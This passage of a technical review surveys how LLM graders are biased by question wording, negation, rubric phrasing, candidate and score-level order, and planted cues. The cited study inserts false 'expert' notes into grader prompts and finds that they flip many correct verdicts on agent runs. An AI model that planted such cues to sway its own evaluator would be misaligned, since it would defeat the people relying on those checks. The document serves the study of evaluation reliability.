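An older study reports the same lean, but its counts mostly show the opposite. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts and concluded that in English they favour "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement. Yet four of the five answered yes 60% to 65% of the time across "Do you agree that...?" and "Do you disagree that...?", and GPT-4o did so 49% of the time. Braun had compared the "no" answers to the "disagree" question with how often the model rejected the statement when given a neutral choice. That baseline was wrong because a "no" to "Do you disagree?" accepts the statement. The error made ordinary agreement look like a preference for "no". The counts match those of Hwang and colleagues, with the LLaMA models leaning toward yes and GPT-4o slightly toward no.

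### Misread negation, loose opposites or framing

A grader might contradict itself because it overlooks the negation, as some small models do. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) tested typed decision models, which answer a yes/no question with a probability instead of text. Putting "Is it false that" before the question hardly changed the probability, so the decision came out reversed on 97% to 98% of items. Telling one of the models to pay attention to the question's polarity didn't help. LLaMA 3.2 1B's 92% inconsistency on grammar may have a similar cause, since random guessing would have produced only about 50%.

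In *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026), a larger model contradicted itself in a way that overlooking the word "not" can't fully explain. Each item had three possible labels, and the prompt said that exactly one applied. The model was asked whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was one of the other two. The last two questions mean the same thing. Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning off, said no to both "X" and "not X" on 196 of 480 pairs. It was also too reluctant to accept "one of the other two", which contains no "not" to overlook. When the model wrote out probabilities instead of having them read from its first word, it contradicted itself on only 57 pairs and leaned slightly toward yes. Whether a model leans toward yes or no can thus depend on how the developer collects its answers.

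Li and colleagues designed their questions to be exact opposites, but some of Hwang and colleagues' questions aren't. "Avoided" suggests some effort to hold back, so a rambling reply that happens to contain nothing useful neither provides guidance nor, on a strict reading, avoids it. This may partly explain why the OpenAI graders did worst on jailbreak detection. It can't be the full explanation, because GPT-5 still contradicted itself on 5.6% of the items that used "truthful" and "not truthful", which are exact opposites.

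GPT-5's rationales suggest another cause. In one case the forbidden goal was a video game glorifying violence against civilians. GPT-5 said yes when asked whether the reply provided concrete guidance, because the reply listed specific design elements. It also said yes when asked whether the reply avoided such guidance, because the description was only high-level. In another case, about stealing from a charity, it said no to both questions, finding the reply too vague to count as guidance and too specific to count as avoiding it. Each rationale fits the question it answers, so GPT-5 had apparently understood the negation and judged the same reply differently. Hwang and colleagues call this post hoc rationalization, but the graders wrote the rationale before the answer, so the rationale may have produced the verdict. Two selected cases can't show how common this is, though they fit Huang's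 finding that the split is widest where a model is undecided.

Forcing a yes or no answer can also make a hesitant model seem to contradict itself. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models to agree or disagree with proposals such as "He should rob the store" and "He should not rob the store". Rejecting both is consistent if the act is allowed but not required, but human coders found that view in only one of 198 responses. More often, the format hid the model's position. Of 102 responses counted as endorsing an act, only 63 actually did, and most of the rest opposed it, hedged or refused to answer.

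The four small open-weight models in that study agreed with "should" statements 24% of the time and with "should not" statements about 23% of the time. Elkins and Chun attribute this to blindness to negation. In the robbery dilemma, where the money would pay for a daughter's surgery, these models agreed that the man should rob the store 52% of the time and never agreed that he should not. A model that ignored the "not" would have agreed equally often with both statements, so a tendency to answer "disagree" explains that case better.

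A "yes" in reply to a negative question such as "Isn't this toxic?" can mean either that the text is toxic or that it isn't. Huang, Lu and Cai compared the opening yes or no of each reply with the sentence that followed. Under a fixed rule for interpreting the opening word, the two conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. A program that reads only the first word would therefore record the wrong verdict for many replies to negative questions.

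### Questions that suggest their answer

A question can also presuppose that there is a fault. A grader asked "Where is the error in this proof?" has to reject the question to pass a sound proof. "Is the error in step 3?" makes the same assumption and also suggests a possible location.

In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) measured how much naming a candidate answer in the question affects a model's accuracy. In one of their 756 cases, someone wants to sue a national chain whose local store has closed, and the model has to classify the legal question. The correct category is "courts", but "consumer" is a tempting alternative. Across law, medicine and finance, nine open models were right 55% to 62% of the time when given a neutral multiple-choice question. Their accuracy was 67% to 90% when the question named the correct option and 28% to 61% when it named a wrong one. The smallest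 Gemma model fell from 90% with the correct option named to 29% with a wrong one, while the largest LLaMA model fell only from 67% to 61%.

Kim and colleagues also added a reason to the misleading questions, such as the customer's dissatisfaction with the store. Accuracy rose slightly for eight of the nine models, so the harm came from naming the wrong answer, and adding a reason did not increase it. They report that misleading reasons did little harm when the question itself was neutral, but this result is less certain because the question in their published yes/no example of this condition still names the correct category.

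No model answered every yes/no version of any case correctly, but each case had about 63 versions, and half were phrased like "This is not a courts question, correct?", where a bare "no" is ambiguous. The multiple-choice results are better evidence, but they come from models answering questions in a few words without reasoning, not from graders, and the largest model had 70 billion parameters. If the effect carries over to graders, "Confirm that the patch fixes the bug" should produce more false acceptances than "Does the patch fix the bug?", especially with a small grader.

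### Rubrics and examples that lean one way

Rubrics can describe a score level by what the work achieves or by what it lacks. For example, "earns the point if the thesis takes a clear position" and "loses the point if the thesis fails to take a clear position" set the same requirement. Pol and Xie (2025), in *The Effect of Rubric Language on Essay Scoring Accuracy in LLMs*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash mark ten history essays that experts had already scored from 0 to 6. The models used the official rubric, an affirming rewrite and a deficit-worded rewrite. On average, their scores were 0.2 points above the experts' with the affirming rubric and 1.2 points below with the deficit-worded one. With the official rubric, the models matched the experts' scores exactly about 74% of the time, more often than with either rewrite.

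The study used only ten essays and two models, which gives 20 scores per rubric, so four one-point changes in the same direction would shift the average by 0.2. The drop of 1.2 is harder to put down to chance, but it may partly reflect a stricter standard. Pol and Xie checked the rewrites with a program that measures similarity in meaning, but such programs can give high scores to sentences that differ in a crucial word. The essays and the official rubric were also public, so the models may have seen them in training, which would favour the official wording. The study is a good reason to test deficit-worded rubrics, but the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

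The worked examples in an instruction can also bias verdicts. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, gave LLaMA 3.1 8B four examples of graded answers, then asked it to accept or reject 200 answers to questions about videos. People had accepted 56.5% of these answers. The grader accepted 58% when three of the four examples were rejections, but 86% when three were acceptances, including 66 answers that people had rejected. The pattern was the same on a second set of videos, where the grader accepted 83% of answers and people accepted 63.5%.

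On the first set, the grader's d′ was about 0.84 with the acceptance-heavy examples and between 0.43 and 0.93 with the others. Its operating point moved, but its discrimination was poor throughout and did not clearly change. The result comes from one small, older grader and a single set of acceptance-heavy examples. Those examples also covered a different mix of question types, which could account for part of the jump.

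### When passing is the easy answer

A grader tends to pass a reply more readily when passing means giving the answer it already leans toward. This is the case when a grader that leans toward "no" is asked "Does this reply contain harmful guidance?", since "no" passes the reply, or when one that leans toward "yes" is asked "Is this reply safe?" Safety graders usually answer "yes" for unsafe and "no" for safe, according to *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026). The newer models in Huang, Lu and Cai's study all lean toward "no", so with this format they are probably more likely to wrongly pass a borderline reply than to wrongly fail one.

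On average, the 14 graders tested by Hwang and colleagues passed about nine percentage points more replies when asked whether a reply provided forbidden guidance than when asked whether it avoided such guidance. Qwen 2.5 3B's tendency to answer no accounts for some of that gap. The effect was reversed for toxicity, where graders passed about three points fewer comments when asked "Is it toxic?" than when asked "Is it non-toxic?" A developer therefore has to measure the effect on the specific task, and can't infer it from the model's family or another safety check.

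Neither question helps if the grader doesn't notice the fault. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had models check AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The models recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

Many rubrics mix criteria for desirable and undesirable content. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reproduces the grading prompt for HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, which includes criteria for undesirable content that carry negative points. The grader must answer "true" when a bad reply meets such a criterion, and the prompt includes a warning not to answer whether the reply is good. A bias toward answering "true" would raise scores on the desirable criteria and lower them on the undesirable ones, so its net effect depends on how many of each the rubric contains. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026)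 uses separate prompts for the two kinds and replaces yes and no with PRESENT and NOT_PRESENT. Even with these labels, a grader must answer PRESENT when a reply leaves out something it should have included.

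## The order of candidates, criteria and score levels

Reordering the contents of an instruction can change the verdicts it produces, even when the wording stays the same and the order has no bearing on the quality of the work. A pairwise comparison has to present one answer first, a rubric can start from the top score or the bottom one, and a prompt with several criteria has to begin with one of them.

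### Which position wins

Position bias is one of the oldest known faults of AI graders. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that changing the order of the answers alone could change a ranking. With ChatGPT as the grader, a suitable order let Vicuna-13B, an early open model, beat ChatGPT's answers on 66 of 80 questions.

Graders have improved since then, but unevenly. Norman and colleagues showed their 21 graders pairs of chatbot answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins departed from one half. The departure was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.083 for GPT-5.4. Neither size nor vendor predicts the departure well. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.013, much lower than the larger GPT-5.4, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at opposite ends of the list, with 0.002 and 0.125. The researchers had switched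 off built-in reasoning for seven of the 21 graders, including both GPT-5.4 models.

Like the measure of acquiescence bias, this measure can understate how often verdicts are affected, because opposite reversals cancel. Suppose a grader that always picks a winner chooses the first answer in both orders on a share F of pairs, and the second answer in both orders on a share S. The departure is then ½(F − S). A departure of 0.05 therefore means the verdict followed the position on at least 10% of pairs, and possibly on many more.

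In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) counted how often graders reversed their verdicts when the order of two summaries was swapped. Four models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian, and four graders compared the summaries two at a time and had to pick a winner. Each grader judged 1,200 pairs in both orders. At first the longer summary won 74% of the time, so the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length. They also tried placing the article before the summaries and after them.

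| Grader | Reversed pairs, article first | Reversed pairs, summaries first | Verdicts that differ between identical calls, summaries first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | 45.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27.1% | 48.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25.2% | 23.7% | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% |

The last column gives the baseline for chance, measured with repeat runs on 50 of the articles. Chance could explain more than half of GPT-OSS-120b's reversals in the summaries-first layout, but almost none of GPT-4o-mini's.

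In seven of the eight combinations of grader and layout, the grader favoured the summary next to the article. When DeepSeek-V3.1 read the article first, it chose the first-placed summary in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second-placed summary in both orders on 1%. When the summaries came first, those figures were 7% and 26%. Moving a source text from the top of a prompt to the bottom can therefore change which candidate has the advantage.

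Only GPT-4o-mini favoured the second summary in both layouts. In Yagubyan's experiment, however, it favoured the first answer, which won the majority on 21 of 29 questions. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) likewise reports that the favoured position and the strength of the preference depended on which feature the grader was comparing and how the question described it. A developer therefore can't assume that a position bias measured with one prompt will be the same with another.

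Models given the same prompt can also differ greatly in how order affects their choices. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had three models compare pairs of news summaries in both orders, with ties allowed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the summary shown second both times on 68 pairs and the one shown first both times on 38, which is close to balanced. The counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini, and 794 and 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

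Haiku's departure was only 0.041 in the audit by Norman and colleagues, which gave no reason to expect this result. The two studies used different tasks and prompts. Zhang and colleagues asked for only a single letter, which left a model no room to work through the comparison before answering. That may explain much of the difference in results, although neither study tested it.

### Why close pairs suffer most

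A simple model accounts for most of this. Let g be the quality gap between the first candidate and the second, as the grader perceives it, and let b be the grader's preference for the first position. Then

P(first candidate wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(g + b))

This is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and gives one half at zero. Statisticians have used such models for decades to analyze paired comparisons, and *DIAL* (2026) traces the version with an order effect to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977. Swapping the candidates reverses the sign of g and does not change b.

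The table shows how often the better candidate wins when b is 2, for a close pair and a clear one.

| | Close pair (gap of 0.5) | Clear pair (gap of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Better candidate first | 92% | 99.8% |
| Better candidate second | 18% | 88% |
| Average of both orders | 55% | 94% |
| Grader with no position preference | 62% | 98% |

The position preference is equally strong in both columns. It overturns the usual verdict only on the close pair, because there it exceeds the quality gap. Developers often compare candidates this close in quality, such as successive versions of one model or several answers from the same model.

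Under the same model, the estimates of Zhang and colleagues for their three graders correspond to b values of about −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −4.7 for Haiku. (These are double the figures they report, because their formula counts the bias twice.) Ignoring ties, Haiku would pick the second of two equally good summaries about 99% of the time. The first summary would need a perceived advantage of 4.7 to be picked half the time.

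The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports that position bias is strongest when the candidates are close in quality. The bias depends on the gap the grader can detect, which may be small even when one answer is right and the other wrong. Norman and colleagues found that swapping the answers changed the median grader's verdict on 9% of pairs of ordinary chatbot answers, and on 17% of pairs in a harder set where correctness decides the winner. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 8% to 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead changed their verdicts less often on the harder set. They were also the two most accurate graders on that set, which fits this explanation, since a grader that can tell which answer is right detects a large gap.

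One result from Zarei and colleagues looks like a counterexample, but the evidence is weak. They measured how similar the two summaries in each pair were, and the pairs on which graders reversed their verdicts were barely more alike than the rest (0.876 against 0.868, where 1 means identical in meaning). Similarity of text is a poor measure of closeness in quality, because two summaries can use much the same words while one omits the main finding. Almost all the pairs were also near-paraphrases, which left little variation to detect.

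### What swapping restores

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments. Bellibatlu adopted it in the current version of *JudgeSense*. Under the logistic model, averaging the results always puts the better candidate ahead, however strong the position preference, but the preference still shrinks the margin. In the close pair above, the better candidate wins 55% of the time, compared with 62% under an unbiased grader, so its lead over an even split falls from 12 points to 5. Two graders with the same judgment of quality but different position preferences would report different margins between the same two models, and a small test could miss the difference between the models altogether.

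Averaging is only one way to combine the two orders, and the alternatives give noticeably different answers for the same close pair.

| Way of combining the two orders | Result for the better candidate |
|---|---|
| Average the win rates | 55% |
| Count a win only if both orders agree | 17% wins, 6% losses, 77% ties |
| Take the lower of each candidate's two probabilities, then rescale | 71% |
| Average the log-odds | 62% |

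*Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) follows the second rule when it compares two chatbots, and records a tie whenever the orders disagree. The rule is cautious about individual pairs, but its ties include both pairs that really are equal and pairs on which the grader followed the position. All 794 of the pairs on which Haiku chose the second summary in both orders would count as ties. If the two verdicts are independent, the position preference cancels out in the decided pairs, because the odds that the better candidate wins are e^(g+b) × e^(g−b) = e^(2g). Here the better candidate wins 73% of decided pairs, the same as with an unbiased grader. But a strong position preference leaves the developer with fewer decided pairs, since only 23% of such pairs produce a winner, compared with 53% for an unbiased grader.

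The third rule, from *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, uses the probability the model assigns to each possible answer instead of the model's written verdict. In this example, the rule overstates the margin and simple averaging understates it.

The log-odds of a win are log(p / (1 − p)), which in the logistic model is the quantity in the exponent. For the better candidate, they are g + b = 2.5 when it comes first and g − b = −1.5 when it comes second. The average of the two is the true gap, g = 0.5, and half their difference is the position preference, b = 2. Zhang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a model with ties. They also point out that a single order yields only the sum g + b, so more data from that order can't separate the true gap from the position preference. Many commercial models don't output their probabilities, and a developer who has only verdicts needs many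 swapped pairs to estimate b. The same kind of model can include other biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

### Offering a tie

A grader that can't separate two candidates but must name a winner has little basis for choosing besides their order. Letting it answer "Equal" therefore seems an obvious improvement, and it also lets the developer see how often the grader finds a tie. If a grader picks the first candidate 60% of the time when it must choose, it may favour that candidate in 60% of pairs, or it may see half the pairs as ties and favour the first in 30% of all pairs. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices are compatible with any share of ties.

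When Zarei and colleagues added "Equal" as an answer option in their plain prompt, the graders became less consistent in six of the eight combinations of grader and layout. A pair counts as inconsistent if the grader picks the same position in both orders (a reversal), or if it answers "Equal" in one order and names a winner in the other. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, reversals fell from 27% to 13% of pairs, but another 26% were "Equal" in only one order, which raised total inconsistency to 39%.

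DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the new option. With the article first, it answered "Equal" on one of 1,200 pairs, yet its reversals rose from 53% to 70%. Merely mentioning a tie had a framing effect, making the model choose the first summary in 85% of its verdicts instead of 76%. Chance is an unlikely explanation because very few of DeepSeek's verdicts change between identical calls.

"Equal" worked better when the graders had to analyze the summaries first. In another version of the test, a grader wrote an analysis of each summary separately, without naming a winner, and then compared the two on informativeness, consistency, coherence and fluency. For GPT-4o-mini with the summaries first, disagreement on these criteria was 82% with neither measure, 61% with "Equal" alone, 63% with the analysis alone and 36% with both. Using both cut disagreement by 44% to 65% in all eight settings.

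These reductions look larger because they are measured from judging by criterion, which had itself made most graders less consistent than asking which summary was better overall. With the article first, GPT-4o-mini reversed 28% of pairs under the plain forced-choice prompt but disagreed with itself on 36% of comparisons under the full combination. The other seven settings improved on the plain prompt, although a verdict on one criterion isn't quite the same as an overall verdict.

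Much of the new consistency also came from graders answering "Equal" in both orders, which they did in 51% to 67% of comparisons. They named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%. A grader that always answered "Equal" would be perfectly consistent but useless, so a developer needs to report how often the grader picks a winner and how often it contradicts itself. When GPT-4o-mini named a winner both times, its choice followed the position about half the time, as it would with random guessing. The study has no human verdicts, so it can't show whether any of these prompts made the graders more accurate.

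Model settings also affect how often a model answers "Equal". When Zarei and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120b's reasoning effort from low to high, its share of "Equal" verdicts on identical pairs fell from 12.7% to 2.3%. They ran each setting only once, but a developer who changes the effort level will probably change the tie rate.

### The order of score levels

Position bias can affect pointwise grading, even though the grader sees only one piece of work. A rubric that describes five score levels is a list of five options, and the grader can favour a score because of its place in the list.

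*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa et al., 2026) tested six open-weight graders on chatbot answers, stories and news summaries. Each grader scored each item under ten orders of the five score levels, chosen so that every level appeared exactly twice in every position. A grader unaffected by the order would therefore pick each position 20% of the time, whatever scores the work deserved. On the summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, picking it 28% of the time and the last 17%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference.

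A grader like Gemma favours the score level listed last. A rubric that runs from 1 up to 5 ends with the most generous description, so it should produce more false acceptances on borderline work than one that runs from 5 down to 1 and ends with the harshest. The reverse should hold for GPT-OSS-20B, so neither order is safe for every model.

Changing the number of score levels doesn't remove the bias. For five of the six graders, the bias was smallest with three or five levels, and it tended to be larger with two or nine. With two levels, Gemma 3 27B picked the level in one of the two positions about 59% of the time on average, so pass-or-fail rubrics are also affected.

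Xu and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by changing the prompt. Telling the grader to ignore the order of the options left 99% of the bias in place. Writing the levels as prose instead of a list increased the bias by a fifth, while asking for a step-by-step check reduced it by 8%. Adding two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, helped most, reducing the bias by a third. Raising the temperature made no difference, and more reasoning effort helped inconsistently.

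### How many orders are enough

The remaining option is to score each item under several orders and average the results. Xu and colleagues measured the benefit as the increase in correlation with human ratings. Three orders gave about 70% of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave 87%. Scoring ten times in the same order gave only 8%, since at temperature zero the grader gave mostly the same scores each time. Randomly chosen orders did about as well as the balanced set, so a developer can use three to five random orders of the score levels.

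How much shuffling helps depends on the grader. The correlation rose by about 0.08 for GPT-OSS-20B on both sets with human ratings, and by 0.07 for Gemma 3 27B on stories, where its bias had been strong. GPT-OSS-120B, which had little bias, gained about 0.02. Xu and colleagues conclude that shuffling improves agreement with people only for strongly biased graders, but two of their results do not fit this well. Gemma 3 12B was clearly biased on stories and gained nothing there, and Qwen3.5-9B gained 0.05 on summaries with a milder bias.

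Part of the gain probably comes from averaging itself, regardless of position. An average of several scores can be 3.4 or 3.6, which separates items that would all get a 4 from a single call. Qwen3.5-9B's correlation on stories also rose from 0.22 to 0.31 when the researchers only raised the temperature and averaged the scores, which did not change its position bias.

When a grader scored four answers to the same prompt, averaging its scores over orders also changed the top answer on 15% to 41% of prompts, compared with using only the usual 1-to-5 order. Some of these changes may come from breaking ties, because whole-number scores often leave two or more answers tied for first and averaging produces finer scores. That would explain why even GPT-OSS-120B changed its top choice on 21% to 38% of prompts. Whatever the reason, the change affects anyone who uses the grader to select the best of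 several answers or to reward one during training.

### The order of criteria

Many prompts ask for several scores at once, such as coherence, relevance and fluency. Xu and colleagues varied the order of the criteria and kept everything else fixed. The order had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of grader and criterion. Moving a criterion from its lowest-scoring position to its highest-scoring one raised its score by an average of 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the grader and the texts. The largest single difference was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on summaries. The same model scored stories 0.52 points above its average for engagement when that criterion came first, and 0.25 points below when it came fourth.

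A shift of this size matters wherever there is a pass mark. If a story must score at least 4 for engagement, a story that would otherwise pass could fail if that criterion is moved down the list. The shift may happen because the grader writes its scores in order and can see the earlier ones when it chooses the next, but the experiment doesn't test this. Shuffling the criteria and averaging the scores improved agreement with human ratings in 6 of the 12 combinations of grader and dataset, by up to 0.09.

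### Score labels and reference answers

The name of a score level can affect scores, as can its position in the rubric. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) relabelled the levels of a 1-to-5 rubric as letter grades or Roman numerals without changing their descriptions. They also reversed or shuffled the levels. The table shows the share of scores that changed for the most and least consistent of their five graders, as a range across four benchmarks.

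| Change to the rubric | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Levels from 5 down to 1 | 20–24% | 32–46% |
| Levels in random order | 19–28% | 34–37% |
| Letter grades (E to A) | 18–20% | 28–37% |
| Roman numerals (i to v) | 16–23% | 31–40% |

These are older models, and Li and colleagues did not rerun the identical prompt, so an unknown part of each figure is noise. Most of GPT-4o's score changes were of a single point, and its correlation with human scores barely changed. Li and colleagues recommend unusual formats, such as descending levels or letter grades, because these sometimes improved accuracy. The improvements were small and differed between models. Roman numerals slightly helped GPT-4o in most cases but mostly hurt Qwen3-8B, so in practice the advice means trying a few formats on one's own data.

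They also advise against a random order of levels, which lowered accuracy for most graders. This is consistent with the advice to shuffle, because a single random order has its own position bias and is harder to follow, whereas averaging over several orders lets their biases cancel.

Reference answers had a much larger effect. A reference answer is a sample response in the grader's prompt, often accompanied by the score it deserves. Li and colleagues began their research after they added one example of a 4-point response to the prompt of a grader for a financial assistant, and the scores of unrelated responses shifted. In their experiments, a reference answer with a score between 1 and 4 moved the grader's scores toward that score, most clearly for DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen3 models. A developer who includes a typical 4-point answer to help the grader may therefore raise the scores of poor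 work.

A reference answer with full marks changed even more verdicts, between 35% and 49%, but it brought the scores closest to human ratings without drawing them all toward 5. Much of that change is therefore legitimate, since a full-mark answer shows the grader what a correct response looks like. The comparison between full-mark and lower-scored references isn't entirely clean, because the full-mark answers came with the benchmarks, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote the others on request. The experiment also can't separate the effect of a reference's score from the effect of its text.

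## Expert opinions and earlier verdicts in the instruction

A grader often receives work that a person or another model has already assessed. The work may come with a reviewer's comment, a cheaper model's screening result, or a score from an earlier round of grading. Developers pass such remarks on because they might help, but a remark can also act as a *cue*, a phrase that hints at a verdict without giving any evidence for it.

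Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four graders that could check the work for themselves, which should make them the hardest kind to mislead. Each grader read the full record of an AI agent's run and could inspect the result, for example by running code, querying a database, opening files or searching the web. The runs came from five datasets covering web research, file management, databases, command-line tasks and repairs to real software (SWE-Bench Verified). Each dataset has its own automatic check of whether a run succeeded, so the researchers knew the correct verdicts.

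### A false note from an expert

In the control arm, each grader judged every run three times without a note, and the majority judgment counted as its verdict. Brown and colleagues then added a one-sentence note to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the input, and had the grader judge the run three more times. The note stated that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and "determined with confidence" that the agent had met all the requirements or had left some unmet, whichever contradicted the grader's verdict.

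A *harmful flip* is a verdict that is correct without the cue but wrong with it. The harmful flip rate is the number of these flips divided by the number of verdicts that were correct without the cue. On the database tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 was right about 61 of 82 runs without the note and got 29 of those 61 wrong with it, a rate of 48%.

| Grader | Accuracy without notes | Harmful flip rate (average of the five datasets) | Lowest and highest rate on one dataset | Accuracy with false notes |
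|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 40% | 36% and 48% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 39% | 12% and 77% | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 27% | 6% and 48% | 50.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 17% | 3% and 27% | 66.8% |

The grader that was most accurate without notes was the least accurate with them. The highest single rate, 77%, comes from only 47 database runs. Sonnet's low average may be partly due to self-preference, because Sonnet had produced the runs in two of the datasets, including the one where its rate was 3%.

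Even when each verdict is the majority of three runs, some verdicts that were right the first time would have come out wrong on a rerun without a cue, and Brown and colleagues don't report how often that happens. Chance can't explain flip rates of 40%, but it could explain part of the effect of the weakest cue they tried, a remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the run and thought the agent might not have finished. That remark flipped 11% of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for the expert's note.

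### What makes a note persuasive

To find out which features of the note mattered, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a more sensitive task. The model read failed runs and marked which of seven or nine types of error each contained. The note listed every type. The researchers measured the share of previously unmarked types that the grader marked when given the note. For example, if it marked two of seven types without the note and five with it, it had added three of a possible five, or 60%.

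| Feature | Version of the note | Share of unmarked types added |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion or request | An expert found these errors | 65% |
| | An expert flagged these errors, which should be verified | 22% |
| Claimed source | Domain expert | 80% |
| | Reviewer | 69% |
| | No further source | 62% |
| | Automated checker | 54% |
| | Earlier AI grader | 38% |
| Certainty | "Definitely" | 62% |
| | "Likely" | 41% |
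| | "Appearing to" | 35% |
| | "Possibly" | 22% |
| Placement | System prompt | 77% |
| | User message after the run | 66% |
| | One of the agent's own turns | 43% |

The most useful result for someone writing an instruction is the difference between asserting a fault and requesting a check for it. If a developer suspects a particular fault, asking the grader to check for it adds about a third as many unfounded marks as asserting that it is there. Whether the sentence was a statement or a command made much less difference. The note was less persuasive when it credited the finding to a machine than when it added no further source. Scattering 25 copies of the note through the agent's turns had about the same effect as including one.

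These figures come from one grader, and no answer key exists for the types of error, so some of the added marks may be correct. The note about an earlier AI grader also used slightly different wording from the others, which could partly explain its weak effect.

### Failure notes and success notes

When an incorrect note flips a correct verdict, the result is a false alarm if the note reported failure and a false acceptance if it reported success. The table gives the harmful flip rate for each.

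| Dataset | Note asserts failure | Note asserts success |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| File management | 50% | 18% |
| Command-line tasks | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 21% | 36% |

On four of the five datasets, failure notes did more damage. A suggestive remark can make graders reject good work just as easily as it can make them accept bad work, so a team that looks only for false acceptances would miss most of the harm in these four datasets.

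Software repair is the exception, and an important one for a company that merges code based on a grader's verdict. Brown and colleagues suggest two reasons. The graders may have seen SWE-Bench, a well-known benchmark, in training, and the records contain passing tests that the agent had run, which make a claim of success more believable than a claim of failure. SWE-Bench also supplies about half of all the runs, so it can hide the general pattern. With all the runs pooled, Sonnet and Qwen3 look slightly more vulnerable to success notes than to failure notes. Without SWE-Bench, failure notes did at least twice as much damage as success notes to all four graders.

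The failure note is also harder to refute than the success note. A grader can disprove the claim that every requirement is met by finding one clear fault. It can't as easily rule out that some unnamed requirement is unmet, because even if it finds nothing wrong, it may have missed something. The experiment doesn't separate this from other causes, but the explanation fits the excuses that graders found for failing good work.

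### How the graders reached the wrong verdict

Brown and colleagues had three AI models compare each flipped judgment with the judgment the same grader gave without the note, and sort the flips into three types.

In *over-trust*, the grader investigates, reaches the correct conclusion and then overrides it. In one case, an agent had moved 200 customer records into a database. The grader confirmed, with or without the note, that all 200 were there and correctly filled in. But with the note, it wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success but that it would "defer to the expert's judgment", and failed the run. In a subtler case, a web-research answer named a required Wikipedia page in a footnote without pasting the link. The grader accepted this when the note was absent but treated it as a failed requirement when the note was present.

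In *hallucination*, the grader invents evidence or a requirement to support the expert's opinion. One task required three distinct, non-empty macros (stored sequences of editing commands). The grader verified that the agent's macros met every stated condition, then marked the run down because two weren't "meaningful", which the task didn't require.

In *under-investigation*, the grader stops checking too early. One task required an analysis of a real company database with about 300,000 employees, but the agent analysed a table of 12 invented employees. Without a note saying that an expert had approved the work, the grader queried the real tables, noticed the difference and rated the work 25% complete. With the note, it made 11 tool calls instead of 30, dismissed the invented data as a minor concern and rated the work 95% complete.

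Over-trust accounted for 75% of harmful flips in Opus and 67% in Sonnet, while the two open-weight graders' flips were spread more evenly across over-trust, under-investigation and hallucination. Three people independently classified 97 of the flips, and their majority verdicts were 73% over-trust, 18% under-investigation and 9% hallucination. The AI models had labelled 26 of the 97 as hallucination, compared with 9 in the human verdicts, so the published shares probably overstate hallucination.

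Flips were rarer in longer investigations for the open-weight graders, as they should be if carelessness caused them, but more common for the two Claude graders (the correlations with the number of turns were 0.21 and 0.23). Brown and colleagues conclude that telling a grader of the second kind to look harder won't solve the problem. The evidence is weak because the experiment didn't assign the number of turns. An ambiguous run probably takes longer to investigate and also makes the grader more likely to be swayed by the expert's opinion, which would produce the same correlation even if extra checking helped.

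### Labels on the answers

A cue can also be a label on the work itself that gives its origin. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They labelled each text as the work of a human, a human expert, an AI model or an unknown source, then swapped the labels within each pair.

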